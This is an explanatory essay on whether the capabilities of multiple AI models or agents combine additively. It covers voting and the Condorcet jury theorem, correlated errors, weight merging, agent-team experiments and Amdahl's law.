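(x ∘ y) ∘ (u ∘ v) ~ (x ∘ u) ∘ (y ∘ v)

Take four equal cups of water at 10, 20, 30 and 60 degrees. Mixing the first two gives 15 degrees, mixing the last two gives 45, and mixing the results gives 30. If we instead mix the first with the third and the second with the fourth, we get 20 and 40, and then 30 again. As Narens and Luce recount, Pfanzagl showed that structures of this kind have a scale f on which

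f(x ∘ y) = a f(x) + b f(y) + c

where a and b are positive. If the operation is also idempotent, c is 0 and b is 1 − a, so the result is a weighted mean. Their physical example is the temperature of two gases mixed in fixed proportions.

Such a scale is at most an interval scale, because the equation still holds if we replace every value f with rf + s. Both sides are multiplied by r, and both gain exactly one s because the weights a and 1 − a sum to 1. We can therefore put the zero anywhere. With rods, the zero of length is fixed, because adding s to every length would add one s to the left side of the sum equation and two to the right.

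Ratios on such a scale therefore have no meaning, but equal differences do. To build the scale, we need two objects, u and v, that already differ, and we use the gap between them as the unit. If an even mixture of x₂ and u is as warm as an even mixture of x₁ and v, then x₂ is above x₁ by as much as v is above u. Repeating this step gives evenly spaced marks. Mixing gases adds their masses and averages their temperatures, but averaging models adds only the number of models.

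### Votes depend on the grouping

If all voters give the same answer, the vote returns that answer, so voting is idempotent too. It is also not associative, because the result can depend on how the votes are grouped. For example, nine voters in three groups might answer a yes-or-no question 110, 110 and 000, where 1 means yes. The group majorities are 1, 1 and 0, so the majority of the majorities is 1. But the nine votes together include four ones and five zeros, so the overall majority is 0.

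Averages fail the grouping test as well, but they satisfy bisymmetry, and majority voting does not. Arrange nine votes in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row majorities are 1, 1 and 0, so their majority is 1. The column majorities are 1, 0 and 0, so their majority is 0. Because these results differ, majority voting has no weighted-mean scale either.

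Grouping voters affects how often the result is right, as well as the verdict in individual cases. If nine voters are each independently right 70% of the time, a single majority vote is right 90.1% of the time. If they vote in three groups of three and the majority of the groups decides, the result is right 88.0% of the time.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an odd number N of voters are each right with chance p, independently. Then

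chance that the majority is right = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over every k above N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is above one half, this chance approaches 1 as N grows. If p is below one half, it approaches 0. The approach is fast, because for p above one half the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2N(p − ½)²).

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time if a coin toss breaks ties, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8 to 6. The odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p))^d, where p is each adviser's chance of being right and d is the winning margin, so an 8 to 6 majority is as likely to be right as a 2 to 0 majority.

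The evidence from votes does add. Each vote for an answer adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log odds in its favour, and each vote against subtracts the same amount. The procedure in which two people work until they agree on an answer relies on the same arithmetic. But this sum measures the evidence in one particular set of votes, not the team's capability, which is its chance of being right before anyone has voted.

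Positivity can fail even when every voter is independent and better than chance. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best voter alone. Weighting each vote by the voter's log odds of being right avoids this loss. But the strong voter then has a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the strong voter always decides and the team is right 90% of the time, the same as its best member.

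### Many answers from one model

Condorcet's theorem is about a single question. On a test, a model's chance of success varies from question to question, so voting can lower its score even when its average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on half of a test's two-option questions and a 40% chance on the other half. If it answers each question once, it scores 60% on average. A majority vote over many answers gets almost all of the first half right and almost all of the second half wrong, for a score of about 50%.

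With more than two options, the vote converges to the model's most common answer to each question, whether or not that answer is correct. A correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several options. Once a team is large enough to return the model's most common answer nearly every time, joining it to another such team rarely changes the result.

In September 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič reported how 13 open models behave in teams of up to 30 members. The table shows averages across the models, with the last column giving the gain from a plurality vote when the team grew from 2 members to 30.

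| Benchmark | One answer right | At least one of 30 right (pass@30) | Gain from voting, 2 to 30 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 54.4% | 0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0% | 28.9% | 1.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 47.1% | 1.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 67.7% | 0.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1% | 88.4% | 0.8 points |

GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a difficult selection from a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On every benchmark, the correct answer was often among the thirty, but voting did not always pick it. The thirty-member vote scored between 4.8 and 20.1 points below pass@30, the share of problems for which at least one of the thirty answers was correct.

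They also estimated how often each model gives each answer to each question, and used only those frequencies to predict the vote's score. Across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and team size, the predictions were off by 0.48 points on average. The samples were independent by design, so the match mainly confirms the arithmetic. The more informative result is the prediction that even an unlimited team would beat a single answer by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the benchmark.

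Two models reasoned before answering regardless of the instructions, and voting in teams of 30 raised their scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The other models' scores changed by at most one point in either direction. Raising the temperature did not produce similar gains. For one model it increased pass@30, but the extra variety was in the wrong answers, and the voting result did not improve.

The same researchers tested averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and they combined estimates by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms. The expected squared error of a team then splits into two parts:

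squared error = (bias on the question)² + (scatter between answers)²/N

Averaging a model's estimates reduces their scatter but not their bias. Across ten models, the bias was typically about 2 orders of magnitude and the scatter about 0.75, so bias made up 87% of the squared error. Averaging estimates from infinitely many copies of a model could remove at most the other 13%. The average error fell from 1.84 orders of magnitude for one estimate to 1.71 for thirty. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are implausible, but bias still made up 82% of the squared error on a cleaned set of 385 questions.

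### Effective team size

Correlation between members limits a team in a way that one formula captures. If N members are each right with chance p and their results are independent, the share of members who are right has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large. The effective team size is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

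N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced this correction for surveys in 1965. With ρ = 0.5, a team of 30 is equivalent to 1.9 independent members, and no team is equivalent to more than 2. For any fixed positive ρ, the limit is 1/ρ.

A ceiling alone does not rule out an additive scale. Speeds cannot exceed that of light, for example, but they can be converted to a scale that adds. The formula here rearranges to 1/N_eff = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. Subtracting ρ and taking the reciprocal gives N/(1 − ρ), which adds exactly when two teams join, provided ρ stays the same. But this only counts the members, in a unit that changes with ρ, and does not measure how good they are.

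In June 2026, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allowed the correlation to change with team size. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard as the group grows. Their law sets ρ = cN^(−β), so that

N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The exponent β determines what happens in large teams.

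| Value of β | Regime | Effective size of a large team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard ceiling | Approaches 1/c |
| Between 0 and 1 | Sublinear | Grows like N^β/c |
| 1 or more | Linear | Grows in proportion to N |

They tested the law mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents. In the debate condition, each agent answered, then twice read the others' answers and revised its own. The fitted ceiling was about 1.2 on both MMLU-Hard and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 1.8 on GSM-Hard. When fitted to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, the law predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5%.

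These ceilings measure the variety of a team's answers. A unanimous team has an effective size of 1, and a team split evenly between two answers has an effective size of 2, whether the answers are right or wrong. So a strong team can have a very low effective size. Qwen3-8B, which scored 87.2% on MMLU-Hard when working alone and reasoning at length, had an effective size of 1.02 in debating teams of five.

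Less variety did not mean less accuracy either. In one control, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. This raised the effective size of a team of 30 to about 6 on GSM-Hard, but accuracy stayed within 5 points of the debating teams' on all three benchmarks. Most of the gain from debate seems to come from having a second try. Fortuna and Bertalanič's September results are consistent with this, since revision added 26.5 points on GSM8K with one teammate and 26.6 with 29.

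The two papers treat the correlation between independent samples differently. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent samples have ρ = 0 by construction, so N_eff equals N. But when they fit their law to MMLU-Hard answers given before any communication, they get c = 0.93 and β = 0, which limits N_eff to about 1.1. In the September paper, independent samples from one model have correlations between 0.53 and 0.97.

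The difference lies in what each calculation holds fixed. On a single question, one sample's success has no bearing on another's, so their correlation is zero. Across a whole test, one sample's success suggests that the question is easy, which makes it likelier that the other also succeeded. The September paper therefore uses

ρ = (variance of p_k across questions) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where p_k is the chance of success on question k and p̄ is the average chance. The June paper's fitted values come instead from the variety of the answers. A value of ρ or c from one paper cannot go into the other's calculations without a conversion.

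The imagined test with chances of 80% and 40% also shows why effective size does not determine accuracy. Its ρ across questions is 0.17, so a team has at most six effective voters. The usual approximation gives 69% accuracy for a vote among six independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, but a large team would actually score 50% on this test.

### Different models, shared mistakes

Different models could escape these limits if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the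 same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will be less able to correct one another's mistakes.

Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that judged other texts were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

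*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the limit for voters who share a hidden source of error. If each voter is right with chance a, and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When a is 0.7 and ρ is 0.4, the vote levels off at about 80% correct. Condorcet's theorem would promise 100%.

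Still, combining different models sometimes gives better results than any one of them. On the Fermi problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged one estimate from each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The combined estimates had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.95 for the typical model and 1.80 for the best. The models' biases had a correlation of about 0.6, low enough to partly cancel. Averaging thirty samples from one model cannot cancel its bias, because all thirty share it.

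On questions with definite answers, the same five models scored 39.8% by voting, 7.8 points above their average but 2.5 points below the best of them. A team chosen from the strongest models scored 83.2%, while its best member scored 86.8% alone. These teams gave a weak model's vote the same weight as a strong one's.

Voting works better when the models are close in ability. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers in recordings of council meetings with three versions of one model, each given different examples or context. The versions scored 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%, and their majority vote scored 87.7%. Varying the inputs to a single model can therefore provide some of the benefit of combining different models.

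Choosing models that complement each other can bring larger gains. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a system scored 49.8% when a complementary mix of models proposed answers, and 38.0% when the best model made every proposal. In a second comparison, the scores were 81.2% and 78.6%. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) reports that weighted teams of small models beat much larger models at detecting emotions in text.

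These gains are real improvements in capability, and they are evidence that combining models can do more than average their abilities. But the gain from adding a model depends on where it makes errors as well as on its score. No additive scale fits, because two models with the same score can improve a third by different amounts.

### Merging weights

Merging produces one network that takes no more computation to run than each of its parts. The models usually need a shared origin, so developers train separate copies of one base model on different material to produce several experts. Networks trained from scratch may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated numbers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, describe the usual explanation for why related networks can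 be averaged. Good solutions tend to lie on straight paths along which error stays low, so a point halfway between two of them is usually good as well.

Two methods from 2022 and 2023 underlie much of the later work. "Model soups" take the plain average of the experts' weights. "Task arithmetic" subtracts the base model's weights from each expert's to get a task vector, then multiplies the sum of the task vectors by a fixed number and adds the result to the base model's weights.

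Averaging the weights of identical copies of an expert model, as in a model soup, returns the same expert. Task vectors, which are the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's, do add. They can be added in any order or grouping, and adding one to its copy doubles it. But this doubles how far the weights move from the base model, not the model's capability, and moving twice as far in the same direction can overshoot a good solution. Two opposite task vectors also cancel, whereas joining two rods always adds length.

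Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit depends on the number of experts. They built 10,866 merged models from base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and experts in nine fields, including algebra, physics and programming. They recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Averaged over the possible groups of k experts, it followed

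loss = L + A/(k + b)

where L is a floor that larger base models lower, and A and b are fitted constants. Five of the nine experts gave more than 85% of the total improvement, and six gave more than 90%. Benchmark scores levelled off even earlier, at around three experts in the models they highlight.

The explanation resembles the one for averaged estimates. Each expert's task vector is partly a common direction and partly scatter, and averaging k of them divides the variance of the scatter by k. Near a good solution, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the excess loss falls roughly as 1/k. Its reciprocal then grows by an equal step with each expert, which looks additive. But the law describes an average over many groups of different experts. It doesn't provide a score for each expert that predicts the result of a particular merger, and merging identical experts would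 gain nothing.

Merging also gains less when the experts are similar. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, show that when experts' weights have correlation ρ, the variance of an equally weighted merger of n experts is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. This equals 1/N_eff from the formula for teams. Their argument is weaker where it links the variance of weights to performance, but their experiments do show a plateau. With one merging method, the score on MATH was 11.8% for two experts, 15.8% for four and 15.4% for ten. With another, the scores were 10.1%, 16.2% and 15.0%.

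Merging more accurate experts can produce a less accurate model. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared image classifiers after 256 and 2,048 steps of training. The longer training raised the experts' average accuracy on their own tasks from 88.4% to 90.0%, but lowered the merged model's accuracy by about 3% with three common merging methods. Li and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which longer training fits each task better but makes the weights more sensitive to the particular training examples, which harms the merged model.

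This seems to violate monotonicity, the condition that better parts cannot make a worse whole. The test is slightly imperfect, because each expert's accuracy is measured on its own task, while the merged model has to handle all of them. An expert that improves on its own task may have become worse at the others.

Average scores can also hide a large loss in one ability. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) merged expert models for mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. With a base model of 4 billion parameters, task arithmetic retained 91% of the experts' performance on average across eight benchmarks. But the score on tool use fell from the expert's 66.0% to 31.1%, barely above the scores of the other experts, which had never been trained on tools.

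The same merged model scored 48.2% on one programming benchmark, above the programming expert's 44.4%. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, the best method reached 59.7% against the expert's 47.3%, so experts in other subjects had helped. Tool-use performance again fell by more than 40% with every method that only combined weights. The only approach that fully preserved it at 4 billion parameters scored 66.1%. That approach trains a new model under the experts' guidance, so it needs more data and computing than averaging weights.

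## Parallel copies and teams of agents

Instead of merging several models into one, developers can run separate copies side by side. Whether this adds capability the way joining rods adds length depends on whether we measure how much work the copies finish or how hard a task they can do.

### Tasks per hour

Suppose an agent fixes six unrelated software bugs an hour. Two copies fix twelve an hour, and ten copies fix sixty. Engineers call this rate throughput.

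Throughput passes every test that length passes. We can rank any two groups of agents by throughput. The total does not depend on the order or grouping in which the agents join, and every agent that fixes anything raises it. An agent that fixes three bugs an hour can replace any other that fixes three. Throughput is also on a ratio scale, so ten copies are worth exactly ten times one copy to someone with a long list of such bugs.

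Shared mistakes don't reduce the benefit of adding copies when the copies divide a list of bugs, though they do make a large voting team perform like a smaller one. Two copies that would fail on the same bugs still fix twice as many of the others as one copy could in the same time. But the list has to be long enough to keep every copy busy, and each copy needs its own computing power.

The hardest bug that the group can fix stays the same. Take a weak agent that fixes ten easy bugs an hour and never a hard one, and a strong agent that fixes four an hour of either kind. On easy bugs, one weak agent beats two strong ones. On hard bugs, no number of weak agents matches a single strong one, so the Archimedean condition fails. We could count all bugs together, but then an easy bug counts as much as a hard one. (If the weak agent had a small chance of fixing a hard bug, extra copies would act as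 repeated attempts, and their chances would combine as they do with a perfect checker.)

### Sums, bests, worsts and averages

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' contributions combine into the group's result. Fortuna and Bertalanič apply this classification to teams of language models. The last two columns of the table show the result for four members who contribute 2, 3, 3 and 8, and the result after a fifth member who contributes 3 joins them.

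| Type of task | Group's result | With people | With AI systems | Four members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sum | Shovelling snow | Clearing a list of unrelated bugs | 16 | 19 |
| Disjunctive | Best | Solving a riddle | Many attempts and a perfect checker | 8 | 8 |
| Conjunctive | Worst | Climbing on one rope | A pipeline in which every stage must work | 2 | 2 |
| Compensatory | Average | Guessing the weight of an ox | Averaging numerical estimates | 4 | 3.8 |

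Only the additive rule works like joining rods. The other three are idempotent, meaning that combining equal values gives that same value. On a conjunctive task, a new member can lower the group's result but never raise it.

Some tasks that look additive are only partly so. Fortuna and Bertalanič classify brainstorming as additive and count the group's result as all the different ideas its members produce. If two members have 20 ideas each and 15 are the same, the pair has 25 different ideas, and if all 20 are the same, the second member adds nothing.

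They also point out that the type describes how a system combines its members' work, so the same benchmark can be of different types for different systems. SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, is conjunctive if one agent finds the fault, another writes the repair and a third tests it, because a failure at any stage spoils the result. It is disjunctive if every agent attempts the whole repair and the system uses tests to pick one that works. Knowing the benchmark is therefore not enough to tell whether the agents' capabilities will add.

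In Steiner's account, these rules give a group's potential performance, and poor coordination or low effort then lowers the actual result, as it did for Ringelmann's rope pullers on an additive task. Steiner also described a fifth type, the discretionary task, in which the group decides how to combine its members' contributions. Agents that talk to one another while they work mostly do tasks of this type. No formula predicts their result, so researchers have to measure it.

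### Work that only partly divides

Many large jobs consist of some parts that several workers can do at once and others that have to happen in sequence. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the sequential part limits what extra processors can do. If a share f of the work divides evenly among N copies, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If a ten-hour task is 90% divisible, one hour of it has to run in sequence however many copies there are. Ten copies split the other nine hours into 54 minutes each, so the task takes 1.9 hours and the speed-up is about 5.3. A hundred copies need 65 minutes, for a speed-up of 9.2. No number of copies can finish in less than an hour, so the speed-up never exceeds 10.

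This is the same formula as the one for effective team size, with the indivisible share in place of the correlation ρ. It can also be rescaled to be additive, but the rescaled value is just the number of copies.

Amdahl's formula assumes that dividing the work takes no extra time. If each copy instead adds three minutes of explaining, waiting and merging to the ten-hour task, the task finishes fastest with about 13 copies, in 2.3 hours. With a hundred copies, it takes 6.1 hours.

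When there is a deadline, a group's speed can determine whether it succeeds. If the result is due in two hours, ten copies that lose no time to coordination can deliver it, while five cannot. Ten copies therefore rank above five in a capability order that includes a time limit, although each copy is no better at any step of the work.

### The best of several graded attempts

On some tasks, an attempt gets a score, such as the speed of a program, rather than a mark of right or wrong. If a computer can do the scoring, a developer can run N agents separately and keep the best result, which researchers call best-of-N sampling.

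For any fixed target score, an attempt either reaches it or falls short, so the arithmetic of repeated attempts still holds. But each target gives its own scale, so one model may be twice as good as another at reaching 60 points and five times as good at reaching 90.

Researchers usually report the expected best score instead, and it does not add. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, model it by assuming that scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N independent attempts is then approximately

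μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The best of N attempts tends to score near the level that one attempt in N exceeds. If scores follow a bell curve, the fraction of attempts more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N).

The approximation is too high for practical values of N. √(2 ln N) gives 2.15σ for ten attempts, 3.03σ for a hundred and 3.26σ for two hundred, but the exact values are 1.54σ, 2.51σ and 2.75σ. Going from one attempt to ten therefore gains 1.54σ, the next ninety attempts gain 0.97σ, and a further hundred gain 0.24σ.

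The order of two models can also reverse when each is scored on the best of several attempts. On a single attempt, a model with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2 has a higher expected score than a model with a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 10. For the best of ten attempts, their expected scores are 63 and 67. Monotonicity therefore fails for expected best scores, as it does for pass@N.

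### One hundred agents in different arrangements

Wang and colleagues used this model to explain an experiment on how best to use a fixed number of agents. The 12 tasks included locating the source of groundwater contamination, completing formal proofs and writing fast programs for graphics chips. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each agent had its own workspace and worked for 12 hours, or six on a cybersecurity task.

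The researchers compared 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten. On four tasks they also ran a single team of 100. Team members shared a forum where they could post and read notes at any time, and they had no assigned roles and no manager. A team's score was its best member's result, and only the best team's score was kept.

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. Much of that average comes from one task, in which agents filled gaps in a long formal proof. On that task, the best team closed 55% of the gaps and the best separate agent closed 19%, a gain of 188%. The gains on the other 11 tasks average 12%.

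Averaging percentages also treats every score as if it were on a ratio scale. That is reasonable for the speed of a program, but not for the cybersecurity task, which gives levels from 0 to 16 for milestones reached. The average counted going from level 6 to level 7 as a 17% gain, although nothing shows that the levels are equally far apart.

Ten teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 also scored below the best of 100 separate agents. It scored lower on all four tasks with 100 members than with 64. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted another member's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good solutions quickly, but it draws a large team towards a single approach.

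The evidence for the decline is thin. The researchers did only one or two runs at each of the largest sizes, because a team of 100 working on one task needed 140 high-end chips at once. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest 100 posts and any others the member had not read, while in smaller teams it listed every post. Some of the decline may therefore come from the forum rather than the number of agents.

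The comparison of arrangements is more reliable because it includes smaller teams. The table gives expected best scores for 100 agents on two of the tasks: training a program that classifies the members of a network, and writing a fast program for a graphics chip.

| Arrangement of 100 agents | Network classification (points out of 100) | Chip program (runs per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 81.5 | 11.8 |
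| 20 teams of 5 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| 10 teams of 10 | 95.1 | 16.5 |
| 2 teams of 50 | 100.0 | 14.5 |

If agents joined like rods, each column would show the same number four times. Instead, grouping makes a difference of more than 20 points, so associativity fails. It fails because two ways of joining are mixed: agents join a team by sharing a forum, and teams join a pool from which the scorer takes the best. Pooling alone is associative. Once some agents share a forum and others do not, "100 agents" no longer refers to a single amount.

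With B agents in teams of k, the formula becomes

μ_k + σ_k√(2 ln(B/k))

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of one team's score. On network classification, a separate agent has a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten has a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. With the exact multiples of σ, the model predicts 81.7 for 100 separate agents and 92.1 for ten teams. A single team of 100 is only one sample, so the second term is zero and the team gets just its mean.

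On nine of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win. It predicts poorly when scores are far from a bell curve. On the chip program, separate agents' scores cluster just below 12, so the model's estimate for the best of 100 agents is higher than any of them scored. It predicted a 1% advantage for teams, but the measured advantage was 40%.

The value of an extra agent depends on where it is added. When the total rose from 10 agents to 20, each new agent added 0.64% to the score if all of them worked alone, and 1.27% if the new ones formed a second team. In the team that grew from 64 to 100, the new members lowered the score. On an additive scale, an agent would need to have the same value in all these cases.

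### More hours or more agents

Wang and colleagues compared one agent working for 12 hours with two working for six hours each on network classification. A single agent scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after 12. A team of two sharing a forum reached 57.4 in six hours, and the better of two separate agents reached 57.6. Adding a second agent raised the score far more than adding six hours, and sharing a forum brought no extra benefit at that team size.

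All the runs were planned for 12 hours, and the researchers recorded the six-hour scores partway through. An agent told it had only six hours might have paced itself differently. Still, although agent-hours add exactly, equal totals of them gave unequal results.

Teams had a smaller advantage over separate agents when the model was stronger. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led at every budget on three of eight tasks and tied on three others. Separate agents led by about a point on the formal proof task, and on the cybersecurity task they led until both arrangements reached the top level.

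On the formal proof, one agent running the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol beat one team of ten small-model agents, but the teams did better when both were run repeatedly for the same price. Eight teams cost as much as five frontier-model agents, and the best team scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the frontier model. Repeating the frontier model's runs gained little because its scores varied little between runs.

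### From large gains to large losses

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents in a team worked on the same problem and shared what they found. Other systems divide a task among their members. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the members worked separately and a final step joined their outputs together. The other three had a coordinator, discussion among members, or both. The table gives the range of average results across the four kinds, relative to a single agent.

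| Benchmark | What the agents do | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Research companies as a junior analyst would | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across many web pages | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Carry out common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work through a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | −15% to −2% |
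| PlanCraft | Plan how to make objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The financial questions divide well, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft tasks, which don't divide well, a single agent looks up a recipe, places the materials and makes the object. In a team, the coordinator assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Messages between members then used up much of the team's budget.

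Kim and colleagues matched the total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. This is closer to sawing one rod into pieces and laying them end to end, which leaves its length unchanged, than to adding a second rod. But dividing one agent's work among several changed the average result by between −70% and +81%.

The worst losses came from teams whose members worked separately. Their final step did not compare or check the outputs, so the losses are not evidence against repeated attempts with a good checker. The two studies also had different results for managers. A coordinator produced the largest gain in finance, whereas a manager made Wang and colleagues' teams perform worse than separate agents on all three reported tasks. Workers in those teams could share findings only through the manager and had to wait for it.

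Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes this threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Each of those cases used only 20 tasks, so one task could change a score by five percentage points. Workbench is an exception, since a single agent solved 63% of its tasks and teams that discussed their work still did slightly better.

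A single clear loss is enough to cast doubt on positivity. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work.

### What many copies reach together

Large groups of agents have also solved problems that no single agent is known to have solved. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a solution breaks down at some point in the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, and a computer checked the result in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The work took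 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

If every agent ran the whole time, this comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent. That total measures effort, which adds across agents, but its implications for capability depend on how the agents succeeded.

If the 10,000 agents worked separately and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the proof, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded. A single copy could then already solve the problem, though rarely, and running 10,000 would only add attempts. Alternatively, the proof may have split into many smaller results that different agents could prove at once. The number of agents would then mainly explain why the work took days and not years, as in Amdahl's formula. A third possibility is that the agents built on one another's partial results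 in a way that no single copy could have managed in any length of time, and only in this case would the group have a capability that its members lack.

To tell these apart, someone would have to give the same model the same problem with one agent, then 100, then 1,000, and repeat the runs without letting the agents communicate. The number of agents also doesn't account for the quality of the model or the ideas it started from. Credit for those ideas is disputed. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

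In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) proposes a cleaner test, using a task that a single copy cannot do for structural reasons, such as answering a question whose evidence doesn't fit in one copy's memory. Voting among separate copies cannot help, because none of them has the answer. If a communicating group succeeds, its success comes entirely from the interaction.

Ferreira tried this with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smaller one passed on facts reliably only when it received about three or fewer at a time. The larger one relayed ten facts more than half the time, but lost track when it had to accumulate them over several rounds of messages, so even its teams did not clearly solve the task. On arithmetic problems, three popular forms of interaction did no better than a vote that used the same amount of text. These models are very small, so the failures may not carry over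 to large ones.

Wang and colleagues' chip program gives better evidence that interaction between agents can create something new. The best of about 100 separate agents reached 11.8 runs per millisecond, and eight of the ten teams of ten agents beat that score. Since none of the separate agents exceeded 11.8, a separate agent's chance of doing so is probably below 3%. At least one of ten separate agents would therefore beat it at most about 26% of the time, compared with 80% for the teams.

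This result is useful to anyone who wants a fast program, but it does not support an additive scale. Addition fails whether a group does better or worse than the sum of its members. In Ferreira's test, one copy can do none of the task, so an additive scale must give it zero. The scale must then also give zero to any team of copies, even one that succeeds.

### Speed, number and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

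There is no general rate at which speed can be exchanged for number of copies. One copy that runs ten times as fast has the same throughput as ten ordinary copies, sixty bugs an hour. On Amdahl's ten-hour task, the fast copy finishes in one hour and the ten ordinary copies in 1.9, because the fast copy also speeds up the part that cannot be divided. On Wang and colleagues' network classification task, a second agent added about five points. Doubling one agent's working time, which is what a copy twice as fast would gain before a fixed deadline, added 0.7.

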